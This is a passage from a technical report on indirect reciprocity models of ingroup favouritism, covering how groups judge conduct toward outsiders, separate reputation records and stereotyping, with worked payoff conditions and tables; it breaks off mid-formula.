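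The first scenario also allows border rules that approve of refusals only under some conditions. Suppose the external rule gives a group a bad reputation whenever one of its members refuses an outsider. Since everyone refuses outsiders, nearly every group has a bad reputation, and the border rule only needs to approve of refusing members of such groups. Each group can then justify its refusals by the other groups' bad reputations, although those groups got them by refusing outsiders too.

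Under all 240 norms, helping an outsider from a group in good standing never earns a member a better reputation within their own group than refusing would. Helping a good insider must earn a better reputation than refusing, because otherwise members would not help each other. A group that judges its members by one rule, whoever the recipient is, therefore cannot sustain perfect favouritism. Mistakes in assessment ensure that a few groups are always in good standing. Under a single rule, a member who helps someone from such a group gives up c and gains a good reputation worth br, which is more than c, so members start to help outsiders.

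Masuda examined three ways of making the rules more uniform:

- If the internal and border rules are the same, perfect favouritism disappears. Full cooperation is stable if the external rule is simple standing or stern judging, and partial favouritism can survive if it is image scoring or shunning.
- If the border and external rules are the same, partial favouritism disappears, but perfect favouritism can survive. All groups may agree, for example, that refusing an outsider is always acceptable.
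- If all three rules are the same, only full cooperation is stable, and the shared rule is simple standing or stern judging.

The last result holds in both scenarios, and in a variant where outsiders judge a group by how its members treat both each other and outsiders.

No norm supports both full cooperation and favouritism, so persuading people to help outsiders will have no lasting effect unless observers also change how they judge those who do. In the example with r at one half, everyone earns 1 under perfect favouritism. A lone member who helps every outsider earns 0.5 if its neighbours excuse either choice. If they blame those who help outsiders, it also loses half the help it got from insiders, and its payoff falls to −0.25. Masuda therefore advises against urging people to treat outsiders better without changing the norm.

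### Why a group would police its members

Refusing to help an outsider does not directly harm anyone in the donor's own group, but Masuda argues that it damages the group's reputation, which determines whether outsiders help its members. Suppose that one group in a fully cooperative population begins to excuse such refusals, and its members stop helping outsiders. Other groups mark it bad and refuse to help its members. The members save the cost of helping outsiders but lose the larger benefit of being helped by them, so their payoff falls from 2 to 1 when r is one half.

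This loss does not deter individual members, because in a very large group one member's refusals do not noticeably change the group's reputation, and the refuser saves c each time. The border rule gives each member a personal reason to help. In the example, a member who refuses an outsider from a good group saves 1 but loses a personal reputation worth 1.5.

In a later model, cooperation can fail when people rely too little on personal reputations. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, divide a population into two equal groups. Observers form a stereotype of a group by assessing one randomly chosen member and applying the verdict to the rest. Discriminators use the stereotype with probability p, for insiders and outsiders alike, and otherwise use the recipient's own reputation. With public reputations, stern judging, a benefit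 b of 3, a cost c of 1 and error rates of 2%, a population of discriminators resists defectors when p is 0. When p is 0.67, universal defection is the only stable outcome. The arithmetic resembles Masuda's condition. A personal reputation that counts in only a third of encounters is worth about 1, no more than the cost of helping.

Kawakatsu and colleagues also find that stereotyping can spread despite this effect. If looking up an individual's reputation reduces payoffs enough, discriminators who use only stereotypes earn more than other discriminators and replace them. Unconditional defectors then replace the stereotypers. This doesn't happen in Masuda's model because it assumes that insiders always know each other's individual reputations and that looking them up doesn't reduce payoffs.

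Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, had earlier used game theory to explain why ethnic groups live in peace far more often than they fight. They describe two ways to sustain peace. With "in-group policing", people ignore an offence by a member of the other group because they expect that group to identify and punish the offender. In a "spiral" equilibrium, people cooperate because they expect any dispute to spread quickly beyond the two people who started it. They argue from a range of examples that both arrangements occur in practice. Full cooperation in Masuda's model combines elements of both, since outsiders hold the whole group responsible and its own members hold the individual responsible.

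In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, the economic historian Avner Greif describes a more detailed case from medieval European trade. Merchants bought on credit from strangers in distant towns, although no impartial court had authority over both sides. Many of them belonged to self-governing towns called communes, whose courts openly favoured their own citizens. If a merchant from one commune defaulted on a debt to a member of another, the creditor's court held every member of the debtor's commune liable. It first asked the debtor's court for compensation. If the debtor's court refused, the creditor's court confiscated the goods of any merchant from the debtor's commune within its reach.

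A commune could escape this liability only by ceasing to trade with the other commune. Where that would have cost too much, its court did best to give foreigners a fair hearing and make its own members pay. Greif concludes that strangers could trade because the courts were partial, since each court cared about its community's collective reputation. Merchants also had to be able to prove who they were and which commune they came from. The system was declining by the late thirteenth century, as communities became larger, more numerous and more varied. The parallel with Masuda's model is inexact, because communes used legal force as well as withholding trade. But the reason for policing members was the same: outsiders could hold the whole community responsible for what one member did.

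### Equal groups and a shared norm

Masuda's analysis is static. It tests whether an established population can resist mutants, but not how a population adopts a norm or moves from one to another. It therefore cannot explain how favouritism or full cooperation first arises.

The model also assumes that everyone shares the same norm, which is less plausible when people seldom talk to members of other groups. The second scenario shows that this assumption can be relaxed a little. Populations whose groups use simple standing internally earn the same payoff as populations whose groups use stern judging. Each can invade the other only neutrally, so the two kinds of group could probably coexist. Masuda and Mitsuhiro Nakamura later found that favouritism can also arise under a single standard if each group keeps its own record of reputations.

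Masuda's groups are also alike, and none is larger or more powerful than another. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, study a majority and a minority in a population where everyone's individual reputation is public. Observers judge acts within a group by one of 16 rules and acts between groups by one of 16, which gives 256 norms. If the majority defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority does not have this effect on the majority.

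The condition br > c suggests why. When agents meet at random, members of a 20% minority meet each other in only 20% of their encounters. If the majority never helps them, a good reputation is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to them, less than the cost of helping. Members of the majority meet each other in 80% of their encounters, so a good reputation is worth 2.4 to them even if the minority never helps.

Smit and Santos then let agents learn from their own payoffs by trial and error. These agents reached cooperation that was fair to both groups under fewer norms than the stability analysis had identified. When the benefit of cooperation was low, they reached fair cooperation only if some agents cooperated from the start.

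Even the minority in this model can give help and withhold it. Suppose instead that a class can receive help but has none to give. A group that refuses to help this class loses no help in return. With r at one half and all outsiders belonging to the class, each member would save 0.5 over one turn in each role if the group stopped requiring its members to help outsiders. A border rule that counted refusals could still get individual members to help, because refusing would damage their reputations, but the group would do better without the rule. The incentive to keep it would have to come from third parties who judge the group by how it treats the class and who can withhold their own help.

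## When defectors spread: ignored, excused and counted conduct compared

Masuda's condition, br > c, does not cover groups that ignore how their members treat outsiders. A simpler model can be used to compare ignoring, excusing and counting this treatment. The model is original to this report, but two published studies derive closely related conditions by the same method.

### What a good name is worth

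In each round of the model, every agent is a donor once and a recipient once. In either role, it cannot choose its partner, who is an insider with probability r and an outsider otherwise. All observers share one record and make no errors, and a new judgment takes effect in the next round. Insiders judge acts toward each other by simple standing, and help only insiders who have good reputations. Outsiders are always treated as good recipients, so refusing to help one earns a bad reputation if observers count conduct toward outsiders. Unless stated otherwise, outsiders do not help insiders.

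By the same reasoning as in models without groups, helping pays in a long game if

(chance that the act enters the record) × (value of a good name) > c.

The value of a good reputation is the extra help it brings per round multiplied by the number of rounds it lasts. If only insiders act on the record, the extra help is br per round. The reputation lasts until the agent's next recorded act, which replaces it whether the agent helps or refuses. A good reputation is therefore worth the same whatever the agent's strategy, and an agent that cannot gain by changing one act cannot gain by changing several.

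| Conduct toward outsiders | A good name lasts | It is worth | Insiders help each other if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excused | 1 round | br | br > c |
| Ignored | 1/r rounds | b | b > c |
| Counted, only insiders act on the record | 1 round | br | br > c |
| Counted, outsiders act on it too | 1 round | b | b > c |

Suppose that the benefit of being helped, b, is 3, the cost of helping, c, is 1, and a quarter of encounters are with insiders. A good reputation then brings 0.75 per round. If observers excuse conduct toward outsiders, the reputation lasts one round and is worth 0.75, which is less than the cost of helping. If they ignore this conduct, the reputation lasts four rounds on average and is worth 3.

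### Excused acts restore a bad name

Suppose that insiders never help outsiders and observers excuse this. Each insider helps another insider in a share r of rounds and receives help equally often, so it earns r(b − c) per round.

An unconditional defector has a bad name if it last refused an insider and a good name if it last refused an outsider, so it is in good standing in a share 1 − r of rounds. Insiders then help it whenever they meet it, which earns it br(1 − r) per round. Members earn more than the defector if

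r(b − c) > br(1 − r), which simplifies to br > c.

When r is 0.25, members earn 0.5 and the defector earns 0.5625, so defectors spread. When r is 0.5, members earn 1 and the defector earns 0.75, so a rare defector cannot spread. The same threshold applies if observers blame members for helping outsiders, since defectors never help outsiders.

These figures are for a single defector. As defectors become more common, members receive less help, so a good reputation is worth less. If defectors make up a share x of insiders, members do better than defectors only if br(1 − x) > c. With r at 0.5, members must make up more than two thirds of insiders to drive defectors out. With r at 0.25, no share of members is large enough, so defectors take over and end up with nothing because nobody is left to help them.

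The condition br > c also depends on agents being unable to choose whom they meet. Suppose that each time a defector refuses to help an insider, it can then find an outsider and refuse to help them too. If this doesn't reduce its payoff and it does so before it next needs help, the defector is always in good standing when it needs help. It then earns br per round, which is more than a member's r(b − c) for any r. With r at 0.75, the defector earns 2.25 and a member earns 1.5. Excusing conduct toward outsiders is therefore riskier where people can easily arrange such encounters.

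### Ignored acts leave a bad name in place

If observers ignore conduct toward outsiders, a defector permanently loses its good name the first time it refuses an insider. With r at 0.25, that happens after four rounds on average. Until then the defector earns 0.75 per round, so it collects about 3 in total and nothing afterwards. With r at 0.75, it loses its good name sooner but receives help more often, and again collects about 3.

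A one-off gain of this size matters only if the game is short. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability w, and that observers see an act toward an insider with probability q. If they do not see it, the donor's reputation stays as it was. A member expects to earn

r(b − c) / (1 − w)

over the whole game. The defector keeps its good name from one round to the next with probability 1 − rq, so it expects

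br / [1 − w(1 − rq)].

Members earn more if

(b − c)wrq > c(1 − w).

The table shows the totals when b is 3, c is 1, r is 0.25 and observers see every act toward an insider.

| Chance of another round (w) | Average number of rounds | Member's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2.31 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.36 |

With these payoffs, cooperation holds only if the game lasts more than three rounds on average, so it holds in the longer game and fails in the shorter one. The game must last more than five rounds if observers see only half of the acts toward insiders, and more than 21 if they see only a tenth. The formula assumes that newcomers start with good reputations, but the threshold is the same if they start with bad ones. In that case, a defector gets nothing, and a member has to help at least once before anyone helps it.

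For a game of any length, ignoring conduct toward outsiders protects cooperation among insiders better than excusing it. If observers excuse this conduct and see each act with probability q, the condition becomes

(br − c)wq > c(1 − w).

The left side is smaller than under ignoring, where it is (br − cr)wq. With r at 0.5, w at 0.6 and every act observed, insiders keep helping each other if observers ignore conduct toward outsiders but not if they excuse it. In a long game with r at 0.5, committed members must make up more than a third of insiders to drive out defectors under ignoring, and more than two thirds under excusing.

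### Missing observations and missing reputations

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) finds a similar contrast between two kinds of missing information in a population without groups. In its first model, observers see each act only with a certain probability, and an unseen act leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. If observers see one act in ten, each act is one-tenth as likely to change the donor's reputation, but the reputation lasts ten times as long. These effects cancel exactly, so the conditions for stable cooperation are the same as when observers see everything. Ignoring conduct toward outsiders works in the same way, because it also leaves the donor's reputation unchanged.

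In Kim and Murase's second model, which they call reputation fading, donors and observers can identify a recipient's reputation only with probability q_f and otherwise treat it as unknown. Kim and Murase show that full cooperation requires donors to help recipients of unknown reputation, so a defector receives help whenever its reputation is unknown. Cooperation is then stable only if q_f × b > c, the condition Nowak and Sigmund found for donors who know only some reputations. Excused conduct poses a similar problem, since a defector that has just turned away an outsider also appears to deserve help.

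Glynatsi and colleagues call assessment rules "sticky" when reputations change slowly under them, and find that a good reputation is worth more under such rules. Among the leading eight, strict standing has the widest range of stability in their calculations, and it produces the same reputations as Staying.

The exact cancellation in Kim and Murase's first model requires that agents play long enough for a bad reputation to affect how others treat them, and that everyone share the same record. If observers keep private records and each sees only some acts, their opinions diverge and cooperation becomes less stable. The disagreement arises when observers see different acts among insiders. Ignoring conduct toward outsiders does not cause it if all observers do so, because they all leave out the same acts.

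Kim and Murase also let donors punish, giving up α to reduce a recipient's payoff by β. Under reputation fading, cooperation can then be stable if q_f(b + β) is greater than both c and α, because a bad name brings punishment as well as a loss of help. Punishment also works for excused conduct. If insiders punish other insiders with bad names, and an insider who fails to do so gets a bad name too, a good name is worth r(b + β). With r at 0.25, α at 0.5 and β at 2, it is worth 1.25, which is greater than both c and α. The defector's payoff falls from 0.5625 to 0.4375, below the 0.5 that members earn.

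Punishment works here because people seldom have to use it. Kim and Murase find that punishment does more harm than good when observers often assign the wrong reputation or when intended help often fails. People then punish so frequently that payoffs can fall below those in a population where nobody helps.

### Selective exploiters

Ignoring conduct toward outsiders keeps out unconditional defectors but not selective exploiters, who help insiders and refuse outsiders. A selective exploiter has the same reputation as a member who helps everyone, so it receives the same help. It saves c every time it meets an outsider and therefore earns c(1 − r) more per round. With c = 1, the difference is 0.75 when r is 0.25 and 0.25 when r is 0.75. This difference does not depend on the benefit b or the length of the game.

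Selective exploiters therefore replace members who help outsiders. Insiders continue to help each other, because selective exploiters still help one another and observers still lower the reputation of anyone who refuses to help an insider. Excusing conduct toward outsiders gives selective exploiters the same advantage, but if br is less than c, unconditional defectors then replace the selective exploiters.

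*Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) studies a similar strategy in a population without groups. Observers always see public interactions, which make up a share p of the total, and see private ones with probability q. "Honest" donors help recipients with good reputations in both settings, while "hypocrites" help them in public but refuse everyone in private. Observers may judge private acts by a different rule from public ones, which gives 256 possible norms. Under suitable conditions, 48 of these norms make hypocrisy stable and nine make honesty stable.

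Selective exploiters cooperate with insiders and defect against outsiders, much as hypocrites cooperate in public and defect in private. Both cooperate only where their reputation is at stake. But a hypocrite's private victims belong to the same population as everyone else and can refuse to help it later if they learn what it did.

Outsiders can remove the selective exploiter's advantage if they can retaliate. Suppose they keep their own record of how each insider treats them and help only insiders whose record is good. A good name among outsiders brings an insider b(1 − r) per round and lasts 1/(1 − r) rounds, so it is worth b. Insiders then do better by helping outsiders whenever b > c, even if other insiders ignore this help.

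This defence works only if outsiders have help to give and can tell individual insiders apart. If they recognize an insider only some of the time, and help it when they don't recognize it, the effect resembles reputation fading. With b = 3 and c = 1, they must recognize insiders in more than a third of encounters for the defence to work. If they know only which group someone belongs to, as in Masuda's model, they can retaliate only against the whole group, which gives no single member a reason to change.

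### Counting conduct toward outsiders

If observers count conduct toward outsiders, both unconditional defectors and selective exploiters lose their good reputations when they refuse to help outsiders. Whether this is enough to make insiders help outsiders depends on who acts on those reputations.

Suppose only insiders give help. A member who helps everyone pays c every round and receives br, so it earns br − c. An unconditional defector always has a bad name and earns nothing. A selective exploiter has a good name only after meeting an insider, so it earns r(br − c). When r is 0.75, these strategies earn 1.25, 0 and about 0.94 respectively. Helping everyone is stable as long as br > c.

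If observers count conduct toward outsiders and br is less than c, insiders stop helping each other as well as outsiders, as in Masuda's model. With r at 0.25, a member who helps everyone loses 0.25 per round. If observers ignored conduct toward outsiders, insiders would keep helping each other and earn 0.5 per round.

Counting has this effect because members have to help outsiders, who give nothing back, to keep a good name. When most encounters are with outsiders, most of the help members give is unreturned, and refusing even one outsider can lose them their good name. When encounters with outsiders are ignored, members keep a good name by helping only insiders, who do return help.

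If outsiders also help insiders with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, a good reputation is worth b. Helping everyone is then stable whenever b > c. A member earns b − c, which is 2 for any r, and a selective exploiter earns r(b − c), which is 0.5 when r is 0.25. This result requires outsiders to know each insider's reputation and to have as much help to give as insiders do.

### Counting only some acts

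A community may count some acts toward outsiders and overlook others. Suppose that observers count a share k of them, ignore the rest, and still record every act toward an insider. Donors cannot tell in advance which acts will count. A donor's name then changes in a share r + k(1 − r) of rounds. If only insiders act on the record, a good name is worth

br / [r + k(1 − r)].

Refusing an outsider costs the donor this name only with probability k. Insiders therefore help outsiders if

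kbr / [r + k(1 − r)] > c.

Provided that br > c, this is the same as

k > cr / [br − c(1 − r)].

With b at 3, c at 1 and r at 0.75, observers must count more than 37.5% of acts toward outsiders.

If outsiders act on the record too, b replaces br in the value of a good name, and the threshold falls to

k > cr / [b − c(1 − r)].

Ohtsuki and colleagues derive this same condition for honesty, with r as the share of public interactions and k as the chance that observers see a private one. They explain that if observers find out a donor has refused someone in private, the donor loses b in each round until observers next see it help.

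The table shows the minimum share of acts toward outsiders that observers must count, with b at 3 and c at 1.

| Share of encounters with insiders (r) | Only insiders act on the record | Outsiders act on it too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no share is enough | 11% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 31% |

The two thresholds move in opposite directions as contact with outsiders becomes rarer. If only insiders act on reputations, more contact among insiders makes a good reputation more valuable, so observers can overlook more acts toward outsiders. If outsiders act on reputations too, a good reputation brings the same help from everyone. More contact among insiders then mainly helps an exploiter restore its reputation, because the exploiter soon meets an insider it can help. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore predict that people will be least willing to help in private when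 private interactions are both rare and seldom observed, and they call for experiments to test this.

Below the threshold, partial counting harms insiders without benefiting outsiders. With r at 0.75 and k at 0.3, if only insiders act on the record, they do better by refusing outsiders and accepting occasional bad standing. About 9% of insiders are in bad standing at any time, and other insiders refuse to help them. Insiders' average payoff is 1.36 per round, compared with 1.5 if observers ignored conduct toward outsiders. With r at 0.25, insiders stop helping even each other once observers count more than two thirds of acts toward outsiders.

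Ohtsuki and colleagues find a similar effect when the benefit of help is less than twice its cost. If a quarter of interactions are public and observers see a quarter of the private ones, honesty and hypocrisy are each stable only when the benefit is more than 1.75 times the cost. At a ratio of 1.5, only universal defection is stable. At that same ratio, hypocrisy would be stable if observers saw none of the private interactions, and honesty would be stable if they saw all of them. Ohtsuki and colleagues describe this gap as unexpected and attribute it to the way a reputation earned in public affects private interactions and vice versa.

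All these thresholds assume that donors cannot predict which acts will count. If they can, they will help outsiders only when the act counts, and counting more acts will increase help only in those additional cases.

### Who gains from counting

When counting makes insiders help outsiders, each insider gives up c(1 − r) per round, and outsiders receive b(1 − r) from that insider. With r at 0.75, the insider loses 0.25 and outsiders gain 0.75. Whether insiders get anything back depends on how outsiders decide whom to help.

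The table gives an insider's payoff per round in a long game, with b = 3 and c = 1. In the last two rows, outsiders act on the insiders' record only if it covers how insiders treat outsiders. Otherwise, they give nothing.

| How outsiders treat insiders | r | Conduct toward outsiders ignored | Conduct toward outsiders counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Never help | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
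| Always help | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Always help | 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Help those in good standing | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Help those in good standing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |

Insiders lose by counting whether outsiders never help them or always do, because in both cases treating outsiders well brings insiders no additional help. When r is 0.25, counting also ends cooperation among insiders, as it did when outsiders gave nothing, so insiders lose more and outsiders gain nothing.

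Insiders gain from counting conduct toward outsiders if outsiders respond by helping them often enough. When observers enforce help toward outsiders, insiders gain if this wins them help in more than a share c/b of their encounters with outsiders, or one third in the example. They gain most when they meet outsiders often, because they then have more outside help to win.

The last row assumes that outsiders know each insider's reputation. If outsiders can judge only the group as a whole, members again help them only if br > c. Members help when r is 0.75, and the group gains. When r is 0.25 they do not help, although every member would be better off if all members did.

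The interests of insiders and outsiders therefore conflict most when outsiders have nothing to give or cannot withhold what they give. In these cases, outsiders benefit from being counted as long as insiders keep cooperating, and the total gain exceeds the cost because b > c.

### Agents whose own acts go unrecorded

So far, the excluded class has consisted of recipients. Now suppose observers record how everyone treats the members of a class but not what those members do. The class makes up a share u of the population, agents meet at random, and everyone else helps its members because their reputations are presumed good.

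Unrecorded agents have no reputational reason to help anyone, so defectors spread within the class however large b is. Each unrecorded defector receives b(1 − u) per round from the rest of the population. Agents with records help everyone but receive help only from each other, so they earn b(1 − u) − c. With b = 3, c = 1 and a fifth of the population unrecorded (u = 0.2), unrecorded defectors earn 2.4 and everyone else earns 1.4.

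This arrangement can last if nobody can change class. A good reputation is worth b(1 − u) to agents who have records, so they keep helping as long as this exceeds c. If b = 3 and c = 1, they can support an unrecorded class of up to two thirds of the population. But unrecorded agents always earn c more than the others. If people can join the class, for instance by hiding their identity, everyone does better by joining, and cooperation collapses.

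The rest of the population could instead presume that unrecorded agents are bad and refuse to help them. Agents with records would then earn (b − c)(1 − u), or 1.6 when u is 0.2, and unrecorded agents would earn nothing. This protects cooperation from defectors in the class, but it also makes unrecorded agents outsiders as recipients, so observers must decide how to treat refusals to help them. Cooperation among the others is stable in a long game whenever b > c if observers ignore these refusals, but stability requires b(1 − u) > c if they excuse them.

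Recording even a few of the class's acts changes its incentives. Suppose that observers see a share s of them, that unseen acts leave the agent's reputation unchanged, and that every agent responds to reputations. Agents then do better by helping if the game lasts more than

1 + c / [(b − c)s]

rounds on average. If observers see one act in ten, six rounds are enough, and if they see one in a hundred, 51 are. If they see none, no game is long enough. Recording a small share of acts can therefore keep defectors from spreading within a class, provided that its members remain identifiable and do not know when observers are watching.

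Agents who know whether they are being watched can choose to defect only when they are not. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (2013) calls this cheating, meaning that an individual defects regardless of the recipient's reputation, "at no own reputation cost". People seem to respond to such opportunities. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite an experiment by Engelmann and Fischbacher in which donors helped substantially more when their reputation scores were public.

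## Favouritism that arises without a double standard

Outsiders can receive less help than insiders even when everyone judges all conduct by the same rule and no donor considers a recipient's group. This can happen if each group keeps its own record of reputations. Masuda's remedy for favouritism, judging acts toward insiders and outsiders alike, would change nothing in this case because people already judge that way.

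### Separate records

*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) models a very large population divided into M groups of equal size. As before, r is the share of encounters within a group. All agents are discriminators. Each group has one observer, who sees every act in the population and shares the resulting reputations only with that group. All observers use the same assessment rule, but each independently assigns the wrong reputation with a small probability μ, so their records differ only because of these mistakes.

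The table shows how often members help in the long run if 1% of assessments are wrong and half of all encounters are with insiders.

| Assessment rule | Help insiders | Help outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 99% | 97% |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% |

Under simple standing, the gap between insiders and outsiders is about μ/r, so it nearly vanishes when mistakes are rare. Under stern judging the gap is 1/2 − μ, so rarer mistakes make it slightly larger. Simulations with 1,000 agents gave similar figures. When donors also sometimes failed to help when they meant to, they helped less overall and the gap narrowed, but the pattern was the same.

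### How one mistake spreads

Suppose two villages, East and West, use stern judging, and everyone is in good standing in both records. West's observer then wrongly marks Anna, who lives in East, as bad.

1. Boris, also from East, helps Anna. East still considers him good, but West marks him bad for helping someone it considers bad.
2. Carla, from West, refuses to help Boris. West approves, but East marks her bad for refusing someone it considers good.
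3. Dmitri, from East, refuses to help Carla. East approves, and West marks him bad.

All three followed the rule by their own village's record, yet each village now believes that people from the other one misbehave.

Stern judging does not correct this, because villages that disagree about a recipient also disagree about the donor unless another mistake cancels the disagreement. If 1% of assessments are wrong and everyone acts as donor once per round, villages that begin in full agreement disagree about 17% of people after ten rounds and 43% after 50. In the long run they disagree about half, and rarer mistakes only delay this. Members keep good reputations in their own village because they act on the same record that their village's observer uses to judge them.

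Under simple standing, a disagreement spreads only if the donor's own group considers the recipient bad and another group considers the recipient good. West would have approved of Boris, because this rule accepts helping someone bad. If Carla had refused Anna, East would have marked Carla bad. A donor from East would then refuse Carla and be marked bad in West, but a donor from West would help her and stay good in both villages. The disagreement spreads only through encounters between villages, so each mistake leads to about 1/r bad marks. If only a tenth of encounters are with insiders, a 1% error rate produces a gap of about ten percentage points.

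### When discriminators remain stable

For simple standing, Nakamura and Masuda find that discriminators resist both unconditional defectors and unconditional helpers if

1 < b/c < 1/(1 − r).

The upper limit exists because a discriminator sometimes refuses an outsider whom other groups consider good. An unconditional helper loses c by helping that person but keeps its good reputation in those groups, which is worth b(1 − r). If b is 3 and c is 1, discriminators are stable only if more than two thirds of encounters are with insiders. When r is 0.5 and μ is 1%, the helper earns only about 0.01 more per round, but that is enough for helpers to spread. Their spread does not necessarily end cooperation, because earlier models in which everyone kept private opinions often had stable mixtures of helpers and discriminators under variants of simple standing.

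For stern judging, the condition for keeping out defectors is

b/c > (M − 1)(1 + r) / [1 + (M − 3)r + Mr²].

If r is less than 1/M, agents meet insiders less often than they would by chance, and b/c must also be below (M − 1)/(1 − Mr) to keep out unconditional helpers. With ten groups and a b/c of 3, discriminators are stable if r exceeds about 0.29.

As the number of groups grows, the condition approaches br > c, which is also Masuda's condition for group reputations. In both models, a donor can rely only on its own group to reward it personally. Under stern judging with separate records, other groups' opinions of a recipient are unrelated to the donor's, so helping is as likely to damage the donor's reputation with them as to improve it. With fewer groups, defectors do worse because the outsiders they refuse more often belong to the group judging them, which nearly always considers its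 own members good.

With many groups and b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5, members help in three quarters of encounters and earn about 1.5 per round, the same as under partial favouritism in Masuda's model. They would earn 2 if everyone shared one record. Perfect favouritism is not stable here.

This mechanism differs from that in most experiments on favouritism, where participants know which group their partner belongs to and respond to that. Nakamura and Masuda show that separate records are enough to produce favouritism, and they suggest testing whether its strength depends on the assessment rule people use.

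### Reputations given to whole groups

People can also miss out on help that their own conduct has earned because of stereotypes. In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, one randomly chosen member determines the stereotype of a whole group. Individual reputations and stereotypes can each be public, shared within groups or private, which gives nine combinations. The table shows which source of information leads to the most cooperation among discriminators who use stern judging.

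| Individual reputations | Stereotypes public | Stereotypes shared within groups | Stereotypes private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | either source alone | individual reputations | individual reputations |
| Shared within groups | stereotypes | either source alone | individual reputations |
| Private | stereotypes | stereotypes | no difference |

The better source of information is the one that more people share. A donor who acts on a stereotype seldom surprises observers if everyone holds the same stereotype, even though it is a poor guide to any one person. Kawakatsu and colleagues conclude that how widely information is shared matters more for cooperation than whether it describes individuals or groups.

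In this model, insiders get more help than outsiders only when groups keep separate records, whether of individuals or of stereotypes. Stereotypes alone don't produce favouritism, because donors apply them to their own group too. Stern judging again produces a larger gap in help than the other standard rules.

In the model, agents can also gradually change how much they rely on stereotypes if this raises their payoff. Stereotyping spreads more easily when looking up individual reputations has a high cost, when help is worth little relative to its cost, and when mistakes are common. If all information is private, any lookup cost leads to complete reliance on stereotypes.

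Stereotyping can persist after the conditions that favoured it have gone. When individual reputations are public or shared within groups, heavy stereotyping and no stereotyping are both stable over a range of lookup costs. In one case, with b = 3 and c = 1, agents still rely on stereotypes about 85% of the time when the lookup cost has fallen to 0.35, and abandon them abruptly once it falls further. Kawakatsu and colleagues suggest that stereotypes may have spread in small societies without institutions to broadcast reputations, and then survived when such institutions appeared.

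A population that relies entirely on stereotypes can be highly cooperative as long as it contains no defectors, so a high cooperation rate does not show that it can resist them. Defectors can invade even if looking up individuals takes little effort, because nobody does so and one agent's conduct hardly affects the stereotype of a large group.

In *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, Stewart and Raihani (2023) find a similar problem when people judge strangers by their own experience of a group instead of by third-party reports. A player is more likely to cooperate with a member of a group if more of that group cooperated with the player in the previous round. In a larger group, one defection affects the average less, and cooperation is less robust. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, members of a group can expect cooperation more than half the time only if each player interacts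 with about ten of them or fewer. At a ratio of 20, the limit is about 50. A sudden fall in the benefits of cooperation can turn a favourable stereotype sharply negative, even though nobody has adopted a harsher rule for outsiders.

### Stereotypes about strategies

In these models, people cannot escape a stereotype by behaving differently from the rest of their group. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* replaces group labels with strategies. The "standing" of a strategy is the share of agents with good reputations in a population where everyone uses it. With probability ν, a rare mutant acting as donor ignores the recipient's own reputation and relies on the standing of the common strategy instead. If that standing is 98%, a mutant relying on it treats even a bad recipient as good with probability 0.98.

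With b at 1.5, c at 1 and both assessment and action errors at 2%, the number of stable cooperative combinations of assessment rule and action rule rises from 25 when ν is 0 to 44 when ν is 0.2, and to 60 when ν is 1. None of the original 25 disappears. Eight of the new combinations are about as cooperative as the leading eight, use the same assessment rules, and differ from them only in whether a bad donor helps a bad recipient. Some of these new combinations become stable with very little stereotyping. For simple standing, ν only has to exceed about 3%.

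This form of stereotyping doesn't help against unconditional defectors, who refuse everyone regardless of what they know about them. The new combinations could already resist defectors, and were unstable only because a slightly different cooperative strategy could replace them. The result also depends on the model's assumption that mutants stereotype while residents always consult individual reputations, so stereotyping handicaps the mutants. The model does not show that a population of stereotypers would be stable, and the paper warns that stereotypes can do harm when they rest on categories that people cannot control.

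### How closely opinions must agree

Separate records and stereotypes both affect how well a donor can predict an observer's opinion of the recipient. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* shows that this predictability determines whether discriminators are stable. Suppose again that Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Let h be the chance that any one person considers another good, h_G the chance that Charlie considers Bob good if Alice does, and h_B the chance that he does if Alice does not. When everyone shares one record, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0. When opinions are independent, both equal h.

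Under simple standing, Alice's choice affects her reputation only if Charlie considers Bob good. She should therefore help Bob if the chance of this, multiplied by b, is greater than c. Helping only those she considers good is best for her if

h_G > c/b > h_B,

leaving aside the small effect of Charlie's own mistakes. If opinions are independent, h_G and h_B are equal, and both parts of the condition cannot hold. The paper proves that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent, including norms with more than two reputations. The proof does not rule out stable mixtures of several strategies.

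Rare mistakes can matter a great deal here because they may cause most bad reputations. Suppose everyone sees every act but judges it separately. Under simple standing with very few errors, h_G is close to 1 but h_B is about one half. Alice's bad opinion of Bob is then a poor guide to Charlie's, and discriminators are stable only if b/c is below 2. At higher ratios, Alice does better by helping Bob, because Charlie may think well of him.

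Stern judging requires more agreement about who is good. Helping those with good reputations pays only if

(2h_G − 1)b > c,

because Alice loses her good name with Charlie if she helps someone he considers bad. With b at 3 and c at 1, h_G must exceed two thirds. If everyone judges separately, it is only one half, so discriminators are unstable at any b/c.

Gossip can raise agreement. In one model that the paper analyses,

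1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ),

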